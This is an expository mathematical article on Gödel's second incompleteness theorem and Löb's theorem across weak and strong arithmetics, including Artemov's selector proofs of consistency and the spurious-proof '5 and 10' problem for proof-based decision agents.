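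Pavel Pudlák's 1985 proof stays closer to Gödel's. It uses a definable cut, a formula J(x) for which Q proves that J holds of 0, that if J holds of x it holds of Sx, and that if J holds of x it holds of everything smaller. Induction would imply that J holds of every number, but Q lacks induction, so J may leave out some elements that break familiar laws of arithmetic, and more laws can hold among the rest. In the model of Q with the extra elements a and b, for instance, the formula 0 + x = x holds of the standard numbers but not of a or b. Pudlák found a cut within which Q proves all the axioms of S¹₂.

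1. Suppose Q proves Con(Q), so that it proves that no number encodes a Q-proof of 0 = 1.
2. Then no number in the cut encodes one either. So Q proves that both S¹₂ and Con(Q) hold in the cut.
3. S¹₂ is strong enough for Gödel's own argument, which shows that no consistent theory can interpret S¹₂ together with a statement of the theory's own consistency. So Q would be inconsistent.

Visser notes that this approach also gives Löb's theorem for Q. Kripke's derivation of Löb's theorem from Gödel's carries over to Q if we reason within the cut and apply Pudlák's theorem to Q + ¬φ.

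### The ladder from Q to IΣ1

Some theories between Q and S¹₂ satisfy all three conditions. Visser's answer mentions that his student Andre van Kooij found a finite list of axioms, all provable in IΔ0, that satisfies D1 to D3 for its own proofs. The usual argument for D3 makes proofs grow too fast for IΔ0, so van Kooij needed a different argument, an unusual way of coding formulas, and a language with relation symbols instead of function symbols.

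| Theory | Growth it can prove | Derivability conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Q | x + y and x × y | D1, and probably no others |
| IΔ0 | Polynomials | All three for van Kooij's part of it |
| S¹₂ | Numbers with k², k³ … digits, from a number with k digits | All three |
| EA | 2ˣ | All three, with the usual codings |
| IΣ1 | Towers of exponentials of any height | All three |

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, confirms the entries for EA and IΣ1. Löb's theorem therefore needs far less than PA. It already holds for EA, which is too weak even to interpret IΣ1, as Cheng records. An agent that gives up most of its induction can still prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ.

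### Proofs that a computer has checked

*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2013) presented the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, using the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Paulson used a theory of hereditarily finite sets (finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down), which is as strong as PA but makes the coding easier. Bailitis later derived Löb's theorem from this work in just over 100 lines.

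For arithmetic itself, Bailitis used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and added symbols for list operations to the language. He proved D1 and D2 for his provability formula but left D3 for future work. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster derive Löb's theorem assuming that D1 to D3 hold. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein had already proved Löb's theorem in 2016, but for a formal theory of types, not arithmetic.

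In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, Palalansoukî (2024) announced a proof of the second incompleteness theorem, written in the proof assistant Lean, that needs only IΣ1. Saitou and Noguchi's paper of September 2026 describes the project in full, including its proofs of D1 to D3 and of Löb's theorem for every theory that extends IΣ1 and has a suitable definition of its axioms. Formal proofs written out in IΣ1 would have been very long, so the project shows that each statement is true in an arbitrary model of IΣ1 and then applies the completeness theorem.

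Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, reports a proof written for the proof assistant Agda. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the code, about 50,000 lines, under Coquand's direction. The theory is Alonzo Church's basic recursive arithmetic, which has no quantifiers. It has fourteen axiom schemes, including equations that define functions by recursion, and three rules, one of which is induction.

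Claude's first attempt followed a published paper that contained a false theorem, and it ended with a result that had little to do with Gödel's. In a later version, the function that lists theorems had to list every theorem but could also list non-theorems. If it lists 0 = 1, the theory can verify this by calculation, so a consistent theory obviously can't prove that 0 = 1 is not listed. Agda accepted the proof because it was correct, but the statement was not Gödel's theorem. Coquand advises checking the statement independently. In *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026), he reports that Claude used the same framework for another proof of the second theorem, based on the surprise examination paradox.

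### PA proves that its finite parts are consistent

PA's additional induction lets it prove the consistency of weaker theories. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. His proof uses a partial truth predicate for each n, a formula Trueₙ that defines truth for Σₙ sentences.

For bounded sentences, the formula is true of a sentence if some number encodes a table of truth values for the sentence and its parts that follows the rules for connectives and bounded quantifiers and marks the sentence as true. A Σ1 sentence ∃x A(x) is true if A(n) is true for some n, and A(n) is bounded. A Σ2 sentence ∃x∀y A(x, y) is true if, for some n, the Σ1 sentence ∃y ¬A(n, y) is not true. Each formula in the series includes the one before, so the formulas get longer and none of them works for every n. But for each n, PA proves Trueₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every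 Σn sentence A.

Let F be a finite set of PA's axioms. PA proves Con(F) as follows.

1. Choose n so that Trueₙ covers the axioms in F and all their parts.
2. PA proves each axiom in F, so it proves that each of them is true in the sense of Trueₙ.
3. The rules of logic preserve truth. By induction on the number of lines, every line of a proof from F is true.
4. 0 = 1 is not true, so no proof from F ends with it.

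Step 3 has a gap, because a proof from F can contain formulas that are too complex for Trueₙ. In Grobner's sketch, n depends on the proof, but Con(F) is a claim about all proofs, so PA needs a single n that works for all of them. We can close the gap with Gerhard Gentzen's cut elimination, a method for rewriting any proof so that it contains only parts of the axioms and of the conclusion. PA proves that this method always works.

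IΣ1 has a finite list of axioms, so PA proves Con(IΣ1), and likewise Con(IΣ2), Con(IΣ3) and so on. This gives another proof that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA, because if there were one, PA would prove its own consistency. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet machine-checked partial truth predicates or that PA includes IΣ1 + Con(IΣ1).

Mostowski's theorem gives a separate PA proof of consistency for each finite set of PA's axioms, with a different Trueₙ. PA can't combine these infinitely many proofs into one proof of Con(PA), even though any proof of 0 = 1 in PA would use only finitely many axioms. Selector proofs rely on the fact that a program can produce them all. If a model of PA contains a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1, that proof must use induction axioms of nonstandard length, because PA rules out every proof that uses only IΣn for a standard n.

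The argument for Mostowski's theorem also works for PA + ¬φ, with ¬φ added to a finite set F of PA's axioms. So PA + ¬φ proves that F + ¬φ is consistent, and therefore that F does not prove φ. This means PA proves "if F proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore accept a proof in IΣ5 that it has never seen. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the result covers only proofs in F, not all proofs in PA.

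### Which programs can a theory prove will halt?

More induction also lets a theory prove that more programs halt. A program is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that it halts on every input. For example, suppose an agent receives a number x, checks every proof of up to 2ˣ symbols, and then acts. Its running time is less than a fixed-height tower of exponentials, so EA proves that it always halts. IΣ1 proves that a program always halts if the program computes a limit on the number of repetitions of each loop before starting that loop. The functions that such programs compute are called primitive recursive, and they are exactly the provably total functions of IΣ1.

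The Ackermann function grows faster than all of these. One version has these rules:

- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)
- A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

We prove that the Ackermann function A(x, y) always has a value by induction on x, applied to the claim "for every y, A(x, y) has a value". This claim has the form "for every y there is a z …", which is more complex than Σ1. PA has an induction axiom for it, but IΣ1 does not.

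PA has limits too. Reuben Goodstein described a famous example in 1944. His sequences start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also written in base 2. To get the next number, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, or 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

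Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend the counting order beyond the finite numbers). So 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 2, and 41 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 1. These ordinals get smaller at every step, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. PA can carry out this kind of argument for ordinals below any fixed tower ω^ω^…^ω, but not for towers of every height at once. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

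For any particular starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, since this is a true Σ1 sentence. So if an agent runs a Goodstein sequence to its end before pressing a button, PA can prove for each starting number that the agent will press the button, but it can't prove this for all starting numbers in a single theorem.

Stronger axioms would cover this agent, but not every agent. Consider an agent that takes a number n, finds the n-th PA proof of a statement of the form "program e halts on every input", and runs that e on n. PA is sound, so the agent always halts. Suppose PA could prove this. Then it could also prove that a second program D halts on every input, where D runs the agent and adds 1 to the result. That proof would be the n-th such proof for some n. On that n, the agent would run D, so D's output would be 1 more than itself, which is impossible. So PA cannot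 prove that the agent always halts. The same argument applies to any other sound theory that includes Q and whose axioms a program can recognise, if the agent searches that theory's proofs instead.

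## Can a consistent theory prove its own consistency by some other route?

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. The theorem depends on the theory's axioms, the formula that expresses provability, and the sentence that expresses consistency. Logicians have tried changing each of these, and every change below yields a proof of something that could be called consistency. Each change also has a drawback that matters to an agent relying on the proof.

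### Stronger axioms: Gentzen's proof

The easiest way to prove Con(PA) is to add it as an axiom, as in PA+1. But this gives no reason to believe Con(PA), and PA+1 does not prove its own consistency.

In 1936 Gentzen proved Con(PA) from an assumption that does not mention proofs at all. It concerns the ordinals that appear in the proof of Goodstein's theorem. The ordinal ε0 is the smallest one above all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on. Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite notation, such as ω^ω + 2ω + 3, so numbers can encode these ordinals and a program can tell which of two is smaller. Gentzen assumed that no program can produce an endless decreasing sequence of them. Apart from that, the proof needs only elementary arithmetic:

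1. Assign to each PA proof an ordinal below ε0, which measures how the proof uses induction and lemmas.
2. Show how to turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA proved 0 = 1, repeating step 2 would produce an endless decreasing sequence. There is none, so PA does not prove 0 = 1.

As an example of step 2, suppose a proof derives ∀x A(x) by induction and then uses only A(3). We can replace the induction with three uses of modus ponens, which go from A(0) to A(1), A(2) and A(3). The new proof may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller because, roughly speaking, an induction that works for every number counts as ω, and we have replaced it with a finite number of steps.

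Later versions of the proof replace induction with an infinite rule, the ω-rule, which infers ∀x A(x) from all of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. A proof is then an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) bounds this height. A PA proof of depth d becomes a tree of height at most ω × d. Removing all the lemmas raises the height to at most a tower of r ω's with ω × d at the top, where r is the rank of the most complex lemma, and this is still below ε0. A proof without lemmas contains only parts of its conclusion, so 0 = 1 has no such proof because it has no parts from which to derive it.

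PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε0, but not up to ε0 itself, since it would then prove Con(PA). Gentzen's theory needs induction up to ε0 only for properties that a program can check, and it does not extend PA, because it does not prove all of PA's induction axioms. So his proof could reassure someone who doubts induction for complicated formulas but accepts that a sequence of ordinals below ε0 cannot decrease forever. Tarski reportedly said that it increased his confidence in PA's consistency only slightly.

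Gödel's theorem also applies to Gentzen's theory, so proving that theory consistent takes another assumption. An agent that reasons in Gentzen's theory can prove that PA is consistent, but not that its own theory is.

### A different provability predicate: Rosser's

Let □ᴿφ mean that φ is provable in Rosser's sense, so that some number encodes a PA proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a PA proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, □ᴿ is true of exactly the same sentences as □, because no theorem's negation has a proof. But PA proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1):

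1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so some standard number k encodes a proof of ¬(0 = 1).
2. None of the numbers from 0 to k encodes a proof of 0 = 1. PA can check them one at a time.
3. No number above k can be a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because k is smaller and encodes a proof of the negation.

Step 3 covers any nonstandard "proofs" of 0 = 1 too, since they are all larger than k.

In a 2019 post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list (quoted in full in Artemov, 2019, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*), Heck pointed out that Rosser consistency means little, because Q proves the Rosser consistency of every consistent theory and of many inconsistent ones. An inconsistent theory is Rosser consistent if its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller number than its first proof of 0 = 1. So an agent with contradictory axioms could prove that they are Rosser consistent and then act on a contradiction.

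Rosser's predicate satisfies D1 but cannot satisfy both D2 and D3, and which one fails depends on how we number the proofs. D2 can fail because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, every sentence and its negation would have proofs, so □ᴿφ would depend only on whether φ or ¬φ had the earlier proof. The proofs of φ and φ → ψ could then each come before the proofs of their negations, while the proof of ψ came after the proof of ¬ψ.

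Solomon Feferman described another predicate in 1960, for which D3 clearly fails. It uses a list of the axioms of PA in a fixed order, and an axiom counts only if the list up to that point is consistent.

- D1 holds. By Mostowski's theorem PA proves the consistency of each finite part of the list, so it proves that each of its actual axioms counts.
- D2 holds. If two proofs use only axioms that count, so does the proof that joins them.
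- PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof of this kind. The last axiom on the list that such a proof used would have to count, so the list up to that point would be consistent, yet the proof would derive 0 = 1 from it.

By Löb's theorem, D3 must therefore fail. A proof counts only if a certain list of axioms is consistent, and that is a Π1 claim, which can be true without being provable.

Grobner writes that the central question about provability predicates like Rosser's and Feferman's is whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of formal provability or just one convenient choice. The answer hardly matters for an agent, because if its program acts on the first proof it finds, it acts on proofs in the ordinary sense. PA proves that 0 = 1 isn't "provable" in Rosser's or Feferman's sense, but it can't prove that either sense agrees with □ on 0 = 1, since that would let it prove Con(PA).

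### Weaker axioms: Willard's theories

Beginning in the 1990s, the American computer scientist Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency without an artificial predicate like Rosser's. They are weaker than PA because they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

Willard's theories have symbols for operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the numbers they start from. With division that rounds down, we can express x × y = z, for nonzero x and y, as "z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y". For example, 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3, so 3 × 4 = 12. The theories can have every Π1 theorem of PA, restated in this way, as an axiom. They can therefore prove a great deal about the products that exist, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

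The last axiom states, roughly, that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms above together with this axiom itself. The diagonal lemma makes this self-reference possible. We could add a similar axiom to PA, but the resulting theory would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, would be inconsistent. Willard showed, arguing from outside his theories, that they remain consistent if PA is. Each theory's proof of its own consistency is a single line that quotes the last axiom.

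Multiplication causes trouble because it makes numbers grow quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1025. In general, n steps produce a number with only about n digits if we use addition alone, but about 2ⁿ digits if we square. A theory that proves multiplication total can therefore give a short proof that a number exists with far more digits than the proof has symbols. Such a number is large enough to encode the proof, so the theory can reason about it, as Gödel's argument requires.

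Willard's theories that prove that addition is total can prove their own consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, such as semantic tableaux. To prove φ, a tableau starts from ¬φ and the axioms and breaks them into their parts, splitting into cases when needed, until every case contains a contradiction. A tableau has no rule like modus ponens, which would allow it to prove a lemma and then use it. Every theorem with an ordinary proof also has a tableau proof, but removing the lemmas can make the proof longer by a tower of exponentials. Theories this weak cannot prove that numbers of that size exist, so they cannot prove that the conversion always works. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* notes that tableau consistency and similar notions behave differently over different base theories.

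The restriction on proofs is necessary. Robert Solovay, extending Pudlák's work on definable cuts, showed that if a theory of this kind proves that every number has a successor, it cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs with modus ponens. Let J(x) mean "y + x exists for every y". J holds of 0, and if it holds of x, it holds of Sx, because y + Sx is the successor of y + x. This is true even if the theory does not prove that all sums exist. More definitions of this sort lead to a cut in which all products exist, and Gödel's argument works inside that cut. These definitions are useful only if a proof can apply them as lemmas, which tableaux don't allow.

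If the theory does not prove that every number has a successor, the step from J(x) to J(Sx) fails. Willard showed that such a theory can prove its own consistency even for ordinary proofs. But it can't rule out a largest number, so an agent that used it could not prove that a clock can always tick once more, or that one more line can always be added to a proof.

Willard also explored how far the restriction on proofs can be relaxed for theories that prove addition total. In 2005 he showed that these theories can allow modus ponens when the lemma is Σ1 or Π1. In 2021 he showed that the method fails if tableaux may use every sentence of the form A ∨ ¬A as a logical axiom, even though tableaux already prove every such sentence. With the axiom, a proof can split into the cases A and ¬A, refute ¬A in one case and use A in the other, so A acts as a lemma. A proof-based agent that stores theorems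 and combines them later also uses lemmas, so a theorem about tableaux does not cover its reasoning.

### A different logic: Ford's grounded arithmetic

The computer scientist Bryan Ford changes the logic instead. In classical logic, A ∨ ¬A holds for every sentence A. Ford's grounded arithmetic is paracomplete, meaning some sentences may be neither true nor false. It places no restriction on definitions that refer to themselves, so we can define L as ¬L. In classical logic, this leads to a contradiction. In Ford's logic, we must prove that a sentence has a truth value before we can assume it to prove an implication or reach a contradiction. L has no truth value, so we can't assume it in this way.

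Ford's 2026 paper on Gödel's theorems in grounded arithmetic includes a reflective version of that arithmetic, RGA. Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) describes how RGA obtains a consistency sentence. Ford adds a rule called adoption to form RGA⁺, which is strictly stronger than RGA. This approach therefore requires an extra principle, as Gentzen's proof does, and loses some everyday steps in reasoning.

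### A different statement of consistency: Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps PA's axioms, its logic and the ordinary proof formula, and changes what has to be proved. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x). Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, instead treats consistency as the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and defines what it means to prove such a list in PA. A selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … has two parts:

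- The selector is a program s that, given n, outputs a PA proof of F(n). Artemov requires s to be primitive recursive.
- The verifier is a single PA proof that s works for every input, ∀x Proof(s(x), ⌜F(ẋ)⌝).

Artemov traces the idea to David Hilbert, who wanted a consistency proof to consist of an operation on formal proofs together with a demonstration that the operation always succeeds.

For PA's consistency, the selector uses the partial truth predicates Trueₙ. If d does not encode a PA proof at all, a calculation proves C(d). If d encodes a proof D, the selector constructs a proof of C(d) as follows:

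1. Choose n large enough for Trueₙ to cover every formula in D.
2. D is itself a PA proof of each of its lines. For each line A, PA also proves A → Trueₙ(⌜A⌝). So PA proves that every line of D is true in the sense of Trueₙ.
3. PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense.
4. Therefore PA proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of D, which gives C(d).

A program can carry out all these steps, and PA proves that the program always succeeds.

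The verifier shows that C(x) has a proof for every x, that is, ∀x □C(ẋ). To get from there to Con(PA), PA would need to infer C(x) from □C(ẋ), which is reflection. It can do this for any particular proof. For each number m and sentence φ, PA proves

Proof(m, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For each number m, PA proves "if m encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does encode a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and if it doesn't, PA refutes the "if" part. Artemov calls this explicit reflection, and Gödel noticed it in 1938. It lets PA start from the verifier and derive C(0), C(1) or any other sentence on the list. But this argument covers only one m at a time. The claim for all m is □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that only if it proves φ.

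The gap is easy to see in a model of PA where a nonstandard number c encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1. The verifier's conclusion is still true in this model, so s(c) encodes a "proof" of C(c), even though C(c) is false there. This second "proof" is also nonstandard.

A question from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi led to a simpler example. Let PA^ω be the theory that combines PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where PA+(n+1) has the consistency of PA+n as an axiom. Any proof D in PA^ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some PA+n. Since PA^ω includes the axiom that PA+n is consistent, it proves that D does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov accepts this as a selector proof of PA^ω's consistency in PA^ω. By Gödel's theorem, PA^ω still does not prove Con(PA^ω).

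### How much selector proofs can prove

Gadsby's results show that selector proofs differ from ordinary ones in that they need not be compact. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs its selector produces use axioms from a single finite part of PA. If F(0), F(1), … has a compact proof, PA proves ∀x F(x), because PA proves reflection for each of its finite parts. Conversely, a proof of ∀x F(x) uses only finitely many axioms, so it gives a compact selector proof of the list. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency. His own proof is not compact, because more complicated proofs D need larger n in Trueₙ, and so more induction.

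Gadsby also found exactly which lists have selector proofs when a program can check each F(n). PA has a selector proof of such a list exactly when PA proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

Suppose PA proves this implication. Then PA also proves that every F(x) has a proof, by the following argument. If F(x) is true, a calculation proves it. If F(x) is false, then by the implication PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(x). For the converse, suppose PA proves that every F(x) has a proof. If some F(x) were false, PA would also prove ¬F(x) by calculation, and would be inconsistent.

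So for properties that a program can check, PA has a selector proof of ∀x F(x) exactly when PA+1 has an ordinary proof of it. For instance, PA has a selector proof of Goldbach's conjecture exactly when PA+1 proves the conjecture. When F is C, the implication is the trivial Con(PA) → Con(PA). It also follows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA+1, since PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had independently noticed this in 2019.

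| What PA proves about F | Example of F(x) |
|---|---|
| ∀x F(x) | 0 + x = x |
| ∀x □F(ẋ), but not ∀x F(x) | x does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1 |
| Each F(n) separately, but not ∀x □F(ẋ) | x does not encode a PA proof of "PA is inconsistent" |

PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself. One such theory is PA plus "slow consistency", the statement that IΣn is consistent for every n at which a certain very fast-growing function has a value. PA also has a selector proof of Goodstein's theorem, which it cannot prove as a single sentence. Repeating the construction, by using one selector to prove that another works, gives nothing new.

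Provability in PA has a precise connection with Gentzen's work. Gadsby notes that PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify an infinite ω-rule proof of it whose height is at most some fixed ordinal below ε0. PA can prove that every F(x) has a proof exactly when it can verify an ω-rule proof of ∀x F(x) whose height is at most ε0.

Grobner extended Artemov's theorem to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics. Given a ZF proof, the selector lists the axioms the proof uses, proves in ZF that these finitely many axioms are consistent, and derives that the given proof does not end in 0 = 1. The same method works for every theory that extends PA or ZF in the same language, as long as a program can recognise its axioms.

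### Does this count as proving consistency?

The mathematics so far is undisputed. PA proves that Artemov's selector always works, but it does not prove Con(PA). Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, because each sentence on a list with a selector proof already has an ordinary PA proof. The disagreement is about whether PA has thereby proved its own consistency. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* accepts that it has, and says that the result vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. Gadsby declines to take a side.

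Artemov's best argument comes from ordinary mathematical practice. Complete induction says that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. Everyone agrees that PA proves this, but no single sentence of PA states it for all properties. Mathematicians instead have a selector proof, which is a method that produces a proof for each formula, together with a good reason to think the method always works. However, PA can express its consistency in a single sentence, Con(PA), whereas complete induction has to be stated as a list of sentences, one for each formula.

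Heck objected in 2019 that a similar notion applies even to inconsistent theories. Let T be any theory that contains Q and whose axioms a program can recognise. IΣ1 proves that, for every n, T proves "n does not encode a T proof of 0 = 1". If T is consistent, each of these sentences is true and T proves it by calculation, and an inconsistent T proves everything. IΣ1 therefore proves the claim even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

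Artemov replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov had already considered and rejected, which requires only that proofs exist and does not provide a selector. This difference is smaller than it sounds because, as Gadsby points out, if PA proves ∀x □F(ẋ), there is always a selector that searches for the smallest proof. Artemov's 2024 paper itself describes a selector that follows Heck's argument. If x encodes a proof of 0 = 1, the selector derives C(x) from the contradiction, and otherwise it proves C(x) by calculation. PA can verify this selector too.

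Artemov calls the output of this selector a "fake proof". He requires a selector to come from a "contentual proof", an informal but rigorous argument that shows why D contains no contradiction. In the 2026 paper he adds that defenders of Con(PA) rely on the same kind of judgement when they say that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not. That is a fair reply to the charge of special pleading, but Artemov's own construction does not distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones either. Grobner's theorem does not assume that the theory is consistent, so it also covers PA with 0 = 1 added. The selector carries out the same steps for that theory, and PA verifies that it succeeds. Only the informal argument fails, because one of the axioms is false. The formal proof therefore reassures only someone who already believes the axioms.

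A second objection appears in discussion slides on the seminar page for *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*, a talk Artemov gave at the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow in September 2025. The page doesn't name the slides' author. The slides argue that when we read PA informally, its variables range over the ordinary numbers, so Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. Any informal proof of this from PA's axioms would become a formal proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. According to the slides, the verifier proves a different claim, that certain sentences have proofs, and deriving consistency from that claim requires reflection, which PA lacks. They add that counting infinite lists among the things PA proves would replace PA with a system that has added means of expression and proof.

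Artemov answers that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than that PA is consistent, because in nonstandard models ∀x also covers nonstandard numbers, which do not encode real proofs. But ∀x covers the same extra elements in every theorem of PA, including ∀x (0 + x = x), and nobody thinks that this theorem means more than that 0 + n = n for every number n. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, also argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the list, because adding the list to PA adds no new theorems. This is true of the list as a set of separate axioms. But the same paper also formalises "every sentence on the list is true" as a single sentence, and PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

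Artemov replies to the point about reflection that explicit reflection is enough, because it lets PA derive each C(n) from the verifier. He also says that PA with selector proofs is still PA, since it has no new theorems. Both claims are correct, but they concern one sentence at a time. If we count a selector proof of a universal claim as a PA proof of it, then by Gadsby's result we credit PA with every universal claim that PA+1 proves about properties a program can check. The slides are right that this is no longer what logicians mean by provability in PA.

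### Artemov's claim about self-verifying AI

In November 2026 Artemov claimed that his result removes a "perceived logical barrier" to AI systems and theorem provers that verify themselves. He also uses it against an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human minds can see that a formal system is consistent when the system cannot prove it. Artemov thinks the remaining problems in safe AI are engineering, alignment and formal verification.

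For any proof d, a proof-based agent can use this result to construct a PA proof that d does not end in 0 = 1. But if the agent already has d, it can check this by reading the last line. It needs a guarantee about proofs it has not seen. The verifier covers those too, but it shows only that each C(x) has a proof, and the agent needs C(x) itself for all x at once. Artemov (2024) acknowledges that the value of such a consistency proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

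Proving consistency would not be enough for an agent to rely on an unseen proof that the left button yields 10. The agent needs reflection for that sentence, the principle that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Grobner states that selector proofs provide no general way to infer truth from provability.

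## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own choice?

A proof-based agent chooses by looking for theorems about what happens if it takes each action, but its choice affects which of those "if" statements are true. Because of this loop, an agent with sound axioms and correct proofs can take five dollars when it could have had ten.

### An exact definition

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave a precise definition that he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed for agents in a world where others may predict their choices. The world is a program U that outputs a payoff, and the agent is a subprogram A that outputs an action. The agent has the source code of both. Leaving out an extra rule of Slepnev's for now, it follows two steps:

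1. For each action a, find a number u for which PA proves A = a → U = u.
2. Take the action with the largest u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has prepared two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The code of U computes the prediction by running A again, so the prediction always matches A's output. PA can therefore prove that the payoff is 1,000,000 if A outputs "second box only" and 1,000 if A outputs "both boxes", so the agent takes only the second box.

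This example shows that the agent needs theorems about itself because the description of the world may contain copies of it. If the payoff depended only on the final action, the agent could substitute each action into the description and calculate the result. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains that the aim is an agent that can recognise such copies by deduction.

If the search has a time limit, Kleene's recursion theorem provides a program that fits the definition. Slepnev's agent instead has an oracle, an imaginary device that answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence. No program can do this, so we define the agent by a sentence of arithmetic. For an agent with two actions, let T mean "the agent takes the first action". We want PA to prove that T is equivalent to this claim:

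There are numbers a > b for which PA proves (T → U = a) ∧ (¬T → U = b).

This is a claim about T's Gödel number, so the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable T. If U's definition mentions T, the general form of the lemma defines both together. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* points out that the action and the outcome are then both sentences without free variables, so the outcome is not a function of the action in the usual sense. The outcome depends on the action only because its definition involves the action's Gödel number.

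### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. U outputs 5 if A = 5, and 10 if A = 10. PA proves both A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10 from the code of U alone, so it seems the agent must take 10.

However, the arrow stands for material implication, which is true whenever its first part is false. The agent takes only one action, so one of the two implications is always true simply because its first part is false, as a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* notes. If the agent takes 5, then "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, and so is "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000". If PA proves that the agent does not take 10, it also proves both of these implications, and such proofs are called spurious.

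A spurious proof can cause the very choice that makes its conclusion true. Consider an agent that goes through PA proofs in some order, stops at the first one that gives a payoff for each action, and takes the action with the larger payoff. Let φ be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose φ has a proof, and the agent finds it before any other comparison of the two actions.
2. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
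3. So U = 5, and the first half of φ is true. The second half is true because the agent does not take 10.
4. If PA can prove that the search finds φ first whenever φ has a proof, then PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

So the proof of φ exists, and the agent finds it and takes 5. The axioms are true and every step is valid.

The argument depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. PA also proves the correct comparison, that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. If the agent finds that proof first, it takes 10 and φ is false, so PA does not prove φ. Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument cannot work for every order. If it did, we could swap the roles of 5 and 10 to prove A = 10 as well, and PA would be inconsistent.

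If the agent stops searching at a fixed proof length, □ has to mean "has a proof of at most that length". The argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, and a limit high enough for the agent to reach the spurious proof. An agent could instead read every proof up to some limit before choosing, so that it also sees the correct comparison. Slepnev objects that nothing in the description of the world determines what the limit should be.

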